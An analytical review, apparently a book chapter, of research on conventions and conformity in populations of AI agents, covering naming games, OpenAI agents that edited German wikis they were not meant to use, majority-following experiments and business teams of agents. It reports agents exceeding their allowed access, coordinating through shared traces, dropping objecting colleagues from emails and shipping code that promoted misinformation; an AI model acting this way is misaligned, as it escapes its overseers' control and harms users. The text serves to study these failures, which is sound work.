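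Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two of 1,000 agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs, and it won every run in larger populations. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. "Tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way. Chance cannot explain these reversals, because they became more reliable as the populations grew. The agents followed the same response rule on both networks, but the name that was bound to win differed.

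Whether any name wins can also depend on the network. Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" never agreed when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, the populations again failed to agree. Agents therefore had to keep meeting the same neighbours, so that neighbours' memories came to resemble each other.

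Sparse connections usually slow agreement, by a factor of up to 12 when QwQ-32B chooses between "she" and "he". Agents with fixed neighbours can keep a local agreement that conflicts with the rest of the population.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that such local agreements can last. They ran 432 games on networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours and a choice of ten letters. On networks with tight clusters or a centralised structure, agents matched their neighbours in about nine in ten late encounters, yet several letters usually remained in use across the population. Agents that linked different clusters did worst, because their neighbours gave them conflicting evidence.

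The length of the agents' memories changed how quickly the populations settled, but in opposite directions on different networks.

| Encounters each agent remembered | Encounters before settling, clustered or centralised networks | Encounters before settling, more evenly connected networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 926 | 419 |
| 10 | 190 | 615 |

A population counts as settled here once the number of names in use stops falling, even if more than one remains. When agents had long memories, the clustered networks settled quickly because each neighbourhood soon fixed on its own letter. The games ended after 1,600 encounters, so some of the divided populations might have agreed on one name if play had continued.

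### Populations that mix models

*Who Is the Influencer?* tested seven families of models in mixed populations. Each standard population had 8 large, 8 medium and 8 small models from one family. Each model began with its memory full of its own meaningless label. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families.

In contests between two models, with 12 agents of each, the stronger model's label won 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When the experimenters mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close enough to equal thirds that no model clearly dominated.

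In the three-model populations, all the agents, including the strong ones that eventually won, drifted towards an even mixture of labels before converging on one. The study attributes the strong agents' success to their greater tendency to repeat the majority label in their memory. A strong agent's memory starts full of its own label, so it keeps using that label even after some others have entered. A weaker agent follows its memory less closely, so its own label fades sooner.

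To test this explanation, the experimenters estimated a strength for each model and used it to predict how the population's choices would change from round to round. For Gemma 4, the strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, in order of model size, and the predicted changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.65. This is a weaker test than predicting changes in new populations, because the strengths came from the same runs they were meant to explain.

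A norm in a mixed population can therefore have an identifiable source even if no single agent is responsible for it. For example, a researcher could use a log to trace the winning label to the eight strong agents as a group and to find that their way of using memory helped it win.

### Must a norm be able to vary?

Anagnou and Salge require that similar communities be able to settle on different regularities, so they do not count a regularity as a norm if every rerun produces it. They call such a regularity "social scaffolding" if agents keep it going by influencing one another.

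Their main example is the race for speed among high-frequency trading firms. A dedicated cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, so they push one another to get faster. No market settles on a slower pace, because the first firm to invest in speed would force the others to follow. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, can settle on different outcomes. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, algorithms learned to keep prices high and punish undercutting, but the prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

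By this test, the letter that 24 agents chose from a list of ten is a norm, though Anagnou and Salge consider it a weak case because some letters win so often. Above the thresholds found by Flint and colleagues, the winning word is social scaffolding. Llama 3 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, so that result also appears to fail the test.

When reruns produce different winning names, explaining why a particular name won requires the history of that run. When every rerun produces the same name, the response rule, the population's size and the network explain why it won, and the history only shows how the population got there.

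It is less clear that this difference should decide what counts as a norm. Anagnou and Salge build on a definition by Westra and colleagues (2024), which requires that a community maintain a pattern socially, but not that the pattern could have been different. Lewis does require an alternative that people would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did, but it can be one they would never have reached from a fresh start. Anagnou and Salge explicitly exclude alternatives that would be stable but that no population reaches from similar starting conditions.

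Their own example does not support that exclusion, because the trading firms have no stable alternative, whereas GPT-4o populations do. If all the agents used the losing word, each would keep using it because the others did, and on Lewis's account that is what makes a pattern conventional.

The test also gives an awkward result when a population grows. If a QwQ-32B population has agreed on "Black" or "White", the test counts its word as a norm with 1,000 agents but not with 20,000, although each agent follows the same response rule and would have the same reason to go along with the others. Anagnou and Salge accept that the answer can depend on population size. But the favoured name's chance of winning rises gradually as the population grows, so any line between a norm and social scaffolding has to be drawn somewhere on a continuous scale. Treating arbitrariness as a matter of degree, as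 Simons, Zollman and O'Connor do, avoids the need for a cutoff.

The answer also depends on which conditions count as similar. When 100,000 GPT-4o agents can all meet, "she" always wins, so the outcome fails the test. It passes if reruns may also use a network with four neighbours per agent, where "he" sometimes wins. Anagnou and Salge require similar rather than identical conditions because tiny differences at the start can lead to different norms, but this leaves open how different the network may be.

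A word that was bound to win is still a norm under the broad definition, which covers any shared standard of behaviour. For anyone who wants to change the word, whether it has a stable alternative matters more than whether it counts as a norm. If an operator moved a whole GPT-4o population to the losing word, the agents would probably keep it, but a Llama population moved to "American" would drift back to "Mexican".

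## The agents that shared a public wiki in June 2026

In the naming-game experiments, researchers decided what each agent could see. In June 2026, a much larger population of AI agents developed shared names and wording outside any experiment. The agents were being tested at OpenAI, and they made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis that they were not meant to use. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) argue in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that the agents copied whatever was in view, and that this explains most of the patterns in what they wrote.

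### The episode and its record

Each agent had to answer five or six timed questions by looking up figures on public statistics sites, usually with a wait of ten to ninety minutes between questions. Many agents received the same task at about the same time. An agent on the fourth question could help another still on the second by writing down its questions and answers so far.

Each agent ran for an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, so one group could pass on what it learned to the next only through the wiki's pages.

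Four independent researchers published the record on 4 September 2026. The wiki's operator had helped them recover every edit from the server logs, including edits to pages that a moderator had deleted. The next day, OpenAI confirmed in a statement that its agents had written to "several internet sites" (printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). De Marzo and colleagues describe the tasks as an evaluation, but Simon (2026) reports in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the investigators could not determine whether the tasks were for evaluation or training.

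The published data contain 14,591 saved versions of 4,579 pages. Removing the human accounts leaves 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. De Marzo and colleagues focused on the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test task, because many of the others only posted links. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with all 3,099.

An agent on the wiki could look in two places, the page it was editing and a feed of the latest edits to any page. The wiki had no directory, the agents did not use its search, and 88% of the pages had no links leading to them, so an agent could find most pages only through the feed or by guessing their names. The record is unusually informative because, with so few places for an agent to look, the researchers could reconstruct what it could see just before each edit. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM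 agents* (2026) uses the term "stigmergy" for this coordination through traces left in a shared medium instead of through messages.

### Which page to write on

Of the 1,201 usernames, 403 were first used to create a page and 798 to add to an existing one. When agents added to a page they had not edited before, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time.

Among the pages in those 100 lines, an agent's chance of choosing a page was close to that page's share of the lines. A page with 20 lines got about a fifth of the choices. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. De Marzo and colleagues call this pattern proportional copying. An agent that picked one line of the feed at random and went to that page would choose pages in exact proportion to their share of the lines.

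Pages with many recent lines in the feed usually have many past writers too, so the researchers measured the two effects separately. Among pages with a similar number of past writers, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten lines in the feed as one with a single line. Among pages with a similar number of lines, having a few past writers roughly doubled the chance of being chosen, but further writers made no difference. Agents went to pages that were visible at the time, whether or not those pages had been popular before.

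The researchers then built a simulation from this rule. Simulated agents arrive one after another, and each makes as many edits on as many pages as one of the real agents did. Whenever an agent needs another page, it creates one 26% of the time, the rate in the record. Otherwise, it picks a random line from the last 100 in the feed and writes on the page listed there. Its edit puts that page back at the top of the feed, so the page is more likely to be chosen again. A few pages therefore attract large numbers of agents, much as they did on the real wiki.

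| Usernames that wrote on the page | Share of pages in the record | Share of pages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The close fit does not establish De Marzo and colleagues' conclusion that the agents were not evaluating the pages. Agents with the same task arrived together and needed the same information. If a fifth of the recent edits came from agents working on one task, perhaps a fifth of the next arrivals had that task too and went to its page on purpose. Agents looking for the right page could therefore produce much the same proportions as agents picking lines at random.

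### What name to take

The wiki prompted every editor for a username, and the test instructions included no suggested name. The agents built names from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 usernames contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. "Open" appears in 432 names, "Agent" in 295 and "Scout" in 138.

For eight common pieces, the researchers compared each new name with the 30 names that appeared just before it. The chance that a new name contained a piece was again close to the share of those 30 names that contained it.

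That result alone is weak evidence of copying. If every agent independently put "Agent" in its name a quarter of the time, about a quarter of both the recent names and the new ones would contain it. Copies of one model often make the same choice before they have seen anything from one another. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "default salience".

The timing of the names is better evidence of copying, because recent names predicted a new name better than older ones did. When the researchers fitted both together, the last 30 names had a weight of 0.83 and the 30 before them had 0.19. If agents had only a fixed taste for certain pieces, the two groups would predict equally well. In a separate fit, the names of agents who had already written on the newcomer's first page had a weight of 0.64, against 0.37 for the names in the feed. The pieces agents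 favored changed from hour to hour and from page to page, which copying would explain.

About two of the five most common pieces also changed from one day to the next. "Watcher" was common on 17 June, and "Scout" and "OECD" were common on 20 June. De Marzo and colleagues write that nothing distinguished the popular pieces except that somebody had used them first. This is doubtful for "OECD", because the OECD was one of the sources for the test questions, and more agents may have been working on OECD questions that day. None of the eight pieces used in the timing analysis is a question source.

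The model for names is standard in research on human culture, where it also describes the turnover of first names. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying from the last 30 names and a 7% chance of inventing a new one. No piece is better than any other, so their popularity changes only through neutral drift.

This simulation produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the record, and its most common piece appears 477 times, compared with 432. The researchers chose the 7% rate to match these two figures, so the agreement is not an independent test. The figure of 252 follows from the rate, since 1,201 names with three pieces each contain 3,603 pieces, and 7% of those is 252. More impressively, the model also gets the frequencies in between about right, from the common pieces to the rare ones.

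But a model can reproduce how unequal the frequencies are without explaining why particular pieces were the most common. In the simulation, a different piece could be the most common in every run. If the real episode could be repeated, "Open" and "AI" would probably be common again, because the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half of all the account names referred to the company. Neutral drift is therefore unlikely to fully explain why those two pieces were common.

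### How to word a message

To study wording, De Marzo and colleagues chose 17 pairs of forms that served the same purpose. Two pairs were names coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a task. Seven were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon". The other eight were style choices, such as whether to write "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" and whether to put a comma in "1,234". Some of these forms were very common. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, found labels from "R1" to "R5" in 3,058 of the 14,591 saved versions.

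For each username, the researchers compared the first use of either form of a pair with the forms already on the page. The choices were again close to proportional, with slopes of 0.94 for coined names, 0.86 for habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms.

As with usernames, the page influenced agents more than the feed did. In the 348 cases where one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses elsewhere, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. When the page conflicted with an agent's own earlier choice, the agent followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other pairs.

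The proportions are not exact, because agents sometimes wrote a form that the page did not contain. The formula for wording allows for this:

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the instances in view, and P(A) is the chance that the agent writes A. The floors μA and μB are the lowest chances of writing A and B. The chance of writing A falls to μA when the agent sees only B (ρ = 0), and the chance of writing B falls to μB when it sees only A (ρ = 1). In effect, the agent writes A with probability μA and B with probability μB regardless of what it sees, and otherwise copies a random instance from those in view.

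De Marzo and colleagues interpret the floors as the agent's own habits. The two floors of a pair add up on average to 0.09 for coined names, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits of style. The paper describes each of its three models as having a single free parameter, but this model has two floors to fit for every pair of forms.

The floors also suggest that the slope for habits is too high. In the formula, the slope is 1 minus the sum of the two floors, which gives 0.72 on average, not 0.86. Part of the difference may come from analysing all eight habits together. If agents nearly always write one form of a pair, that form dominates both the pages and new messages, which looks like copying even if no agent copied anything.

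### How far a first push can carry

The floors determine how long an early choice keeps influencing later agents. Suppose agents arrive in groups and each group sees only what the previous group wrote. In one case the first group sees only "#4", and in the other it sees only "confirmed".

Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and those that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The example also needs rates for the reverse cases, in which agents saw only "R4" or only "CONFIRMED". Setting these at 4% for writing "#4" and 14% for writing "confirmed" makes each pair of rates add up to the average for its class.

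In the first group, 95% write "#4". In the second, the share is 4% + 91% × 95%, or about 90%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Group | Share writing "#4" | Share writing "confirmed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% |
| 2 | 90% | 76% |
| 5 | 79% | 60% |
| 10 | 66% | 52% |
| Long run | 44% | 50% |

The long-run share is μA / (μA + μB), which depends only on the floors. By the tenth group, "confirmed" is almost back to its long-run share, so nobody could tell from its share which form the first group had seen. "#4" is still 22 points above its long-run share.

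With floors of zero, the first push would have a permanent effect. If every agent saw only "#4", every agent would write "#4", and so would every later group. If agents saw both forms, the forms' shares would change by neutral drift, and each form's chance of winning would equal its current share, as under pure copying in Tanaka's model. A coined form's share can therefore drift to any level, while a habit keeps returning to what the model writes by default.

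The real floors for coined names may be closer to zero than the measured ones. An agent whose page contained only "#4" could have seen "R4" on another page or in the feed, and the formula would wrongly count its "R4" as a habit. But "R4" is an obvious abbreviation for "round 4", so some agents may have invented it independently.

De Marzo and colleagues write that where agents had a habit, "no amount of copying could move the population away" from it. This is true of the population in the long run, but much less so of a single page. In the example, 86% of the first group follow the page and write "confirmed". Early entries also stay visible on a real page, which slows the return to the default. Half of the pages received their last edit within about an hour of their first, so many were finished before the agents' own habits could have had much effect.

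### A patchwork of pages

The wiki did not converge on one way of writing because agents followed the page they were editing more than the feed. Each page tended to be internally consistent but different from other pages. When a page contained neither form of a pair, recent edits elsewhere influenced its next writer, and later writers copied the form that writer had used.

To measure this patchwork, the researchers calculated how often two uses of the same pair had the same form. Two uses on the same page agreed 19 percentage points more often than two uses on different pages. The researchers then simulated agents that chose pages from the feed and worded their messages by the formula. The gap in this simulation was 15 points, so copying accounts for most but not all of the patchwork. Across the 17 pairs, the simulated rates of agreement differed from the real ones by six or seven points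 on average.

Local agreement also persisted in the experiments by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, but it depended on agents having the same few neighbours throughout the game. The wiki's agents had no fixed neighbours, yet the page's own convention persisted even after every agent that had written on it was gone.

An explanation of these conventions has to specify whether it covers one page or the whole wiki. There may be a simple reason in a page's history why that page uses "#4", but the reason agents use "#4" across the wiki may be different for every page.

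### What the agents could see and what they read

The record contains edits but not page views, so De Marzo and colleagues can show that the visible text predicts what an agent wrote, but not that the agent read it. Agents that wrote on the same page often had the same task, and their instructions may have led them to similar wording, which could also explain the page's apparently strong influence. By contrast, the agent forum studied in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) recorded which agent had read which post.

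Usernames also do not correspond exactly to agents, since one agent could change its name partway through a task and several could use the same generic name. De Marzo and colleagues count a renamed agent as a new one and argue that this "can only weaken the copying effects". But if an agent wrote "R4", changed its name and wrote "R4" again on the same page, they would count it as a newcomer that had copied the page. Renaming could therefore also make copying look stronger than it was.

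Murtuza's analysis of the same data shows how easily a mistake can make agents appear coordinated. An initial test examined pairs of edits made to the same page at around the same time, and found that all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents. The result was highly statistically significant but meaningless, because the program had already removed every pair made by a single agent.

In the corrected test, which covered fewer pages and agents, 89% of the pairs came from different agents. This was less than expected by chance, mainly because the same agent often edited a page several times in a row. De Marzo and colleagues reduce this problem by basing their main tests on each username's first choice.

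### Whether the first writer is a patient zero

De Marzo and colleagues claim that the first agent to write, or one that writes during a lull, determines which convention later agents follow. On a new page, the next agent can see only the form the first writer used. It will use the same form unless it has a habit of its own or picks up another form elsewhere.

Editing in a quiet hour is an advantage because new edits push older ones down the feed. On 16 June, 505 new usernames appeared, and usernames made about five edits each on average. At that rate, a new edit would drop out of the latest 100 in roughly an hour. An edit made just before a lull would stay near the top until the next group of agents arrived, and all of them could see it.

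None of the agents remembered an earlier time, so none could object that things used to be done differently. In the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, a committed minority had to keep repeating its choice to overturn an agreement, but a single wiki entry could keep influencing newcomers after its writer was gone. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an outsider could therefore steer such a population by editing a page, without access to the models or their instructions.

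The claim follows from the copying rule, but nobody has tested it directly on this population. A direct test would involve planting a form on some pages and comparing them with others. De Marzo and colleagues also do not report how often the first form on a page remained its most common one, though this could be calculated from the existing data.

If the claim is right, the first writer on a page comes close to being patient zero for a coined form there, because later writers took the form from the page and a different first entry would probably have led to a different convention. This gives the first writer a stronger role than agent C had in the four-agent naming game, where "dov" had to compete with a word already in use.

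The first writer on a page still has a limited role, because it may have copied the form from the feed. If so, it started the page's convention but did not invent the form, and finding the inventor would mean tracing the copies back through other pages. The first writer matters less for a habit such as "CONFIRMED", which many later agents would have written anyway.

The first writer's influence also came from when and where it wrote. Another agent that wrote the same form there at the same time would presumably have had the same effect. The state of the page and the feed when the next agents arrived therefore explains much more about why the form spread than the first writer's username does.

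Some forms may have had several inventors. Simon describes a separate group of OpenAI agents in July 2026, in which several agents devised the same way of leaving messages without having seen it used. Simon notes that similar instructions or shared training could explain this. If agents on the wiki invented "R4" several times, the earliest "R4" in the record may not have influenced the later ones.

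The earliest recorded use of a form may not be its first use, because the published data start on 1 May and cover four wikis. Within a week of publishing their report, the investigators had added ten more websites to it, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One of them told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period first covered. An agent that appears to have coined a form on the wiki could have read it on one of those other sites.

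## Conformity that carries well-behaved agents to a bad shared position

Whether a wiki page uses "R4" or "#4" makes no practical difference, but other norms are substantive, such as which policy a group of agents supports or how much misinformation they let a news site recommend. A group can settle on such a position even if its members would not have chosen it separately. One possible cause is that each agent follows the majority.

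### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly agents follow the majority when they have no other reason to choose. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The experiment covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents in each group began with the opinion "k" and half with "z". The software then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions and prompted it to choose which opinion to support.

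The prompt described the other agents as friends but did not tell the agent to agree with them, and agreement earned no reward. The agent had no memory and could not see its own current choice. The researchers swapped the two letters at random between steps, so a model's slight preference for one letter could not help either side.

Groups of 50 agents with about ten choices each reached full agreement in all 20 runs when they ran on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, but never did when they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku.

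To describe the agents' behaviour, let m be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first option. The chance that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent effectively tosses a coin, and at a very high β it follows even the slightest majority. Nine of the ten models fitted this curve, each with its own β. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

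Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a ferromagnet, a material such as iron whose atoms act as tiny magnets. Each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others, but heat disturbs this alignment. In a hot magnet the directions stay mixed, but below a critical temperature most atoms point the same way, even if nothing outside the magnet favours a direction. A high majority force corresponds to a low temperature.

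### When agreement sustains itself

Count the first option as +1 and the second as −1. A randomly picked agent's old choice is worth m on average, and its new choice is worth tanh(βm). In the time it takes each agent to choose about once, m therefore changes at a rate of

tanh(βm) − m

For a small lead, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so the rate is about (β − 1)m. The lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1, in which case agreement becomes self-sustaining.

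Suppose that 60% of agents hold the first option, so m is 0.2. The table shows what the formula gives for two values of β. For simplicity, all the agents choose again at the same time in each round, and there is no randomness.

| Round | Share holding the first option, β = 0.5 | Share holding the first option, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
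| Long run | 50% | 98% |

In the second group, the first letter wins only because it was ahead. If the other letter had gained an early lead by chance, it would have won instead.

Full agreement requires a stronger majority force than this, because the last 2% must also join the majority. An agent that sees everyone else agreeing still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia put the threshold for full agreement at β = ½ ln N, where the expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents falls to about one. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, large groups reach full agreement almost as quickly as small ones, but below it the expected time grows exponentially with group size, so a large group will in practice never get there.

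For most of the models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew. The size limit is the group size at which this force falls to the rising threshold. The researchers estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In a separate simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree and split by opinion. The resulting groups tried again and kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

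Poor counting does not explain why some models followed the majority less. When asked which of two letters was more common in a nearly even list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. But a model that can count a list when asked may still miss a slight majority when it isn't asked to count.

The response curve seems enough to produce the group's behaviour. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) reproduced the game after replacing each of six language models with a simple formula fitted to its answers.

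### Newer models

All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and their group-size limits may not apply to later models. A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), measured the majority force for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The force stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew, with no sign of the weakening that limited the older models. The threshold for full agreement still rises with group size.

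*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it would write on its own. It then chose between two of these words, or between its most frequent word and one it had never written, with two unrelated words also available. In some trials, the prompt listed up to ten invented participants who had all chosen the word that the model chose less often.

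| Word chosen by ten other participants | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| An unwritten word close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| An unwritten word partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| An unwritten word far in meaning | 0 points |

A single participant produced a 22-point rise for words the model often wrote itself, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. The tests show that conformity persists in current models and depends heavily on whether the model already finds the group's answer plausible. Because they used one model at a time, they do not establish how large a group of such models could agree.

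### A group that stays where its members would not go

In the game with two letters, neither outcome is worse. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues kept the same design but replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Most pairs were political or social, but a few were trivial, such as tea and coffee. The main experiments used nine models and groups of 50 agents.

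The agents now had preferences, so the formula needs a second number, h, for the strength of their bias towards the first position:

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The majority and the bias can pull in opposite directions. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2, and call the preferred position A and the other B. The formula gives these chances:

| Share of the group on B | Chance that the next agent chooses B |
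|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% |

From an even split, the group moves to A. When 60% or 70% of agents are on B, each agent's chance of choosing B is lower than B's current share, so B still loses ground. The tipping point is about 72% on B. Above it, the group moves towards B and settles with about 94% of agents there, even though every agent would choose A more than two-thirds of the time if the others were evenly divided. A run of unlikely choices could eventually move the group away from B, but in a large group this may take an extremely long time.

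Agents avoid the trap if their preference for A is strong enough. At β = 2, they must choose A more than about 74% of the time when the others are evenly split, and at β = 3, more than 93% of the time. A strong majority force can therefore hold a group to a position that its members would otherwise rarely take.

With the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", Gemma 3 27B groups behaved much like the worked example. Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. Some runs ended on biological sex classification when 70% of agents started there, and nearly all did when 90% started there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. Llama 3.1 8B groups did not get stuck on either option in the gender pair.

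From the fitted values of β and h, the researchers calculated that over 60% of pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B agents, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They tested the calculated boundary on 20 random pairs per model, starting ten runs for each pair with 95% of the agents on the less favoured side. The boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups recovered. Five wordings of the prompt all gave the same shape of curve, though changing the wording could move a particular pair across the boundary.

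De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call the trapped state collective misalignment. They apply the term to any position, harmful or not, that is opposite to the one the same group reaches from an even split. A group stuck on tea would count if it normally chose coffee. The researchers infer the agents' preferences from their responses to lists of other agents' opinions, and an agent that saw no list might answer differently.

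The experiments show more about how a group stays in such a position than about how it gets there, because the researchers set the lopsided starting point. In another test, they added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, and later removed them. The group kept that position, although none of the remaining agents had introduced it or could remember the agents that had. Even a minority can have this effect if it writes more than the others, because an agent responds to the opinions it sees. On the German wiki, for example, agents saw the latest edits, even if only a few agents had made them.

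A complete log would contain the list each choice was based on, but it would rarely show a single decisive source. In the worked example, once a group of 50 has settled on B, changing one other agent's opinion shifts the next agent's chance of choosing A by only about one percentage point.

### Teams that divide the work

Agents can also produce a bad joint result without a majority to follow. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The agents in a team had different roles and worked towards a common goal.

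The researchers set 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethical conduct. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business proposal in a situation modelled on misconduct that US agencies had penalised. Its agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and communicated by email. In the other two, a project manager divided software work among programmers, who approved one another's code. One team built a news recommender and the other built a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

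Language models graded the consultancy proposals on business value and on ethical criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers ran the finished code and counted the misinformation articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, with all scores from 0 to 1.

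| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, which earned them high ethics scores, but 78% of the gap remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

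With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in two settings but was unchanged in the third. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, partly because single GPT-4.1 agents already had low ethics scores. Teams are therefore not always worse than single agents, but testing one agent does not reliably predict how a team will behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the same point about safety in general, that a group does not necessarily have the properties of its members.

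Shen and colleagues' transcripts point to causes other than the majority force. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole project. Some agents objected by email, but others ignored them and left them out of later messages. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without comparing it with their own work.

### Whether every step was innocuous

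Of these studies, the majority experiments come closest to a case where every step was harmless and only the combination went wrong. Each message contained one of two opinions, and a reviewer reading "biological sex classification" would see an ordinary answer to the question. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to compare that answer with what the same agent would choose if the others were evenly divided, which a log of one run doesn't contain.

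In one news-recommender run, a team of agents promoted misinformation because of a single line of code, and recognising the fault required context. The team's documentation listed minimising misinformation among its goals, but another agent wrote code that ranked articles from highest to lowest by 0.7 times their misinformation score plus 0.3 times the system's confidence. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent whose code penalised it. The instructions set a target of 5%, which the single agent also missed.

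The documentation would have looked fine to a reviewer who read nothing else. The formula alone might also have looked fine, because it would suit a list of suspicious articles for human fact-checkers. The fault becomes clear once a reviewer knows that the code chooses articles to recommend. According to Shen and colleagues, neither agent had seen the other's work.

The warning signs were clearer in another run, where an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm. A reviewer could have caught the proposal by reading it alone, but the approval would have looked routine to anyone who hadn't seen the colleague's own code.

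Not every step was innocuous in a consultancy task about bank loans. The client noted in its request that the most profitable customers often included poorer households and certain minority communities, who frequently extended their loans or paid late fees. An agent working alone refused to target them, but a team proposed looking for customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000 and planned to document business reasons in case regulators objected. Anyone reading the request or the final proposal could have seen the problem, but a reviewer who saw only a revenue forecast might have missed it. The team also dropped objectors from its emails, which a reviewer could notice only by comparing the recipients of successive messages.

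The models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study almost never adopted an answer far from their own, but often adopted a nearby one. This suggests that a few agents could move a group far by proposing a series of small changes, each plausible from the position before it, though the researchers did not test this.

### The objection that nothing was at stake

An agent that has no stake in the answer, no memory and no chance to argue has little reason to resist the majority, so its conformity may reveal little about agents doing real work. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* also notes that the agents had no correct answer to find and that none had information the others lacked.

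De Marzo accepts that the design is minimal, but says it measures conformity in its purest form and that goals or rewards should make coordination easier (interview in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). The naming games support his point about coordination, since their agents had memories, earned points for matching, and did agree. But those points encouraged conformity. Rewarding agents for being right might instead encourage them to resist a mistaken majority.

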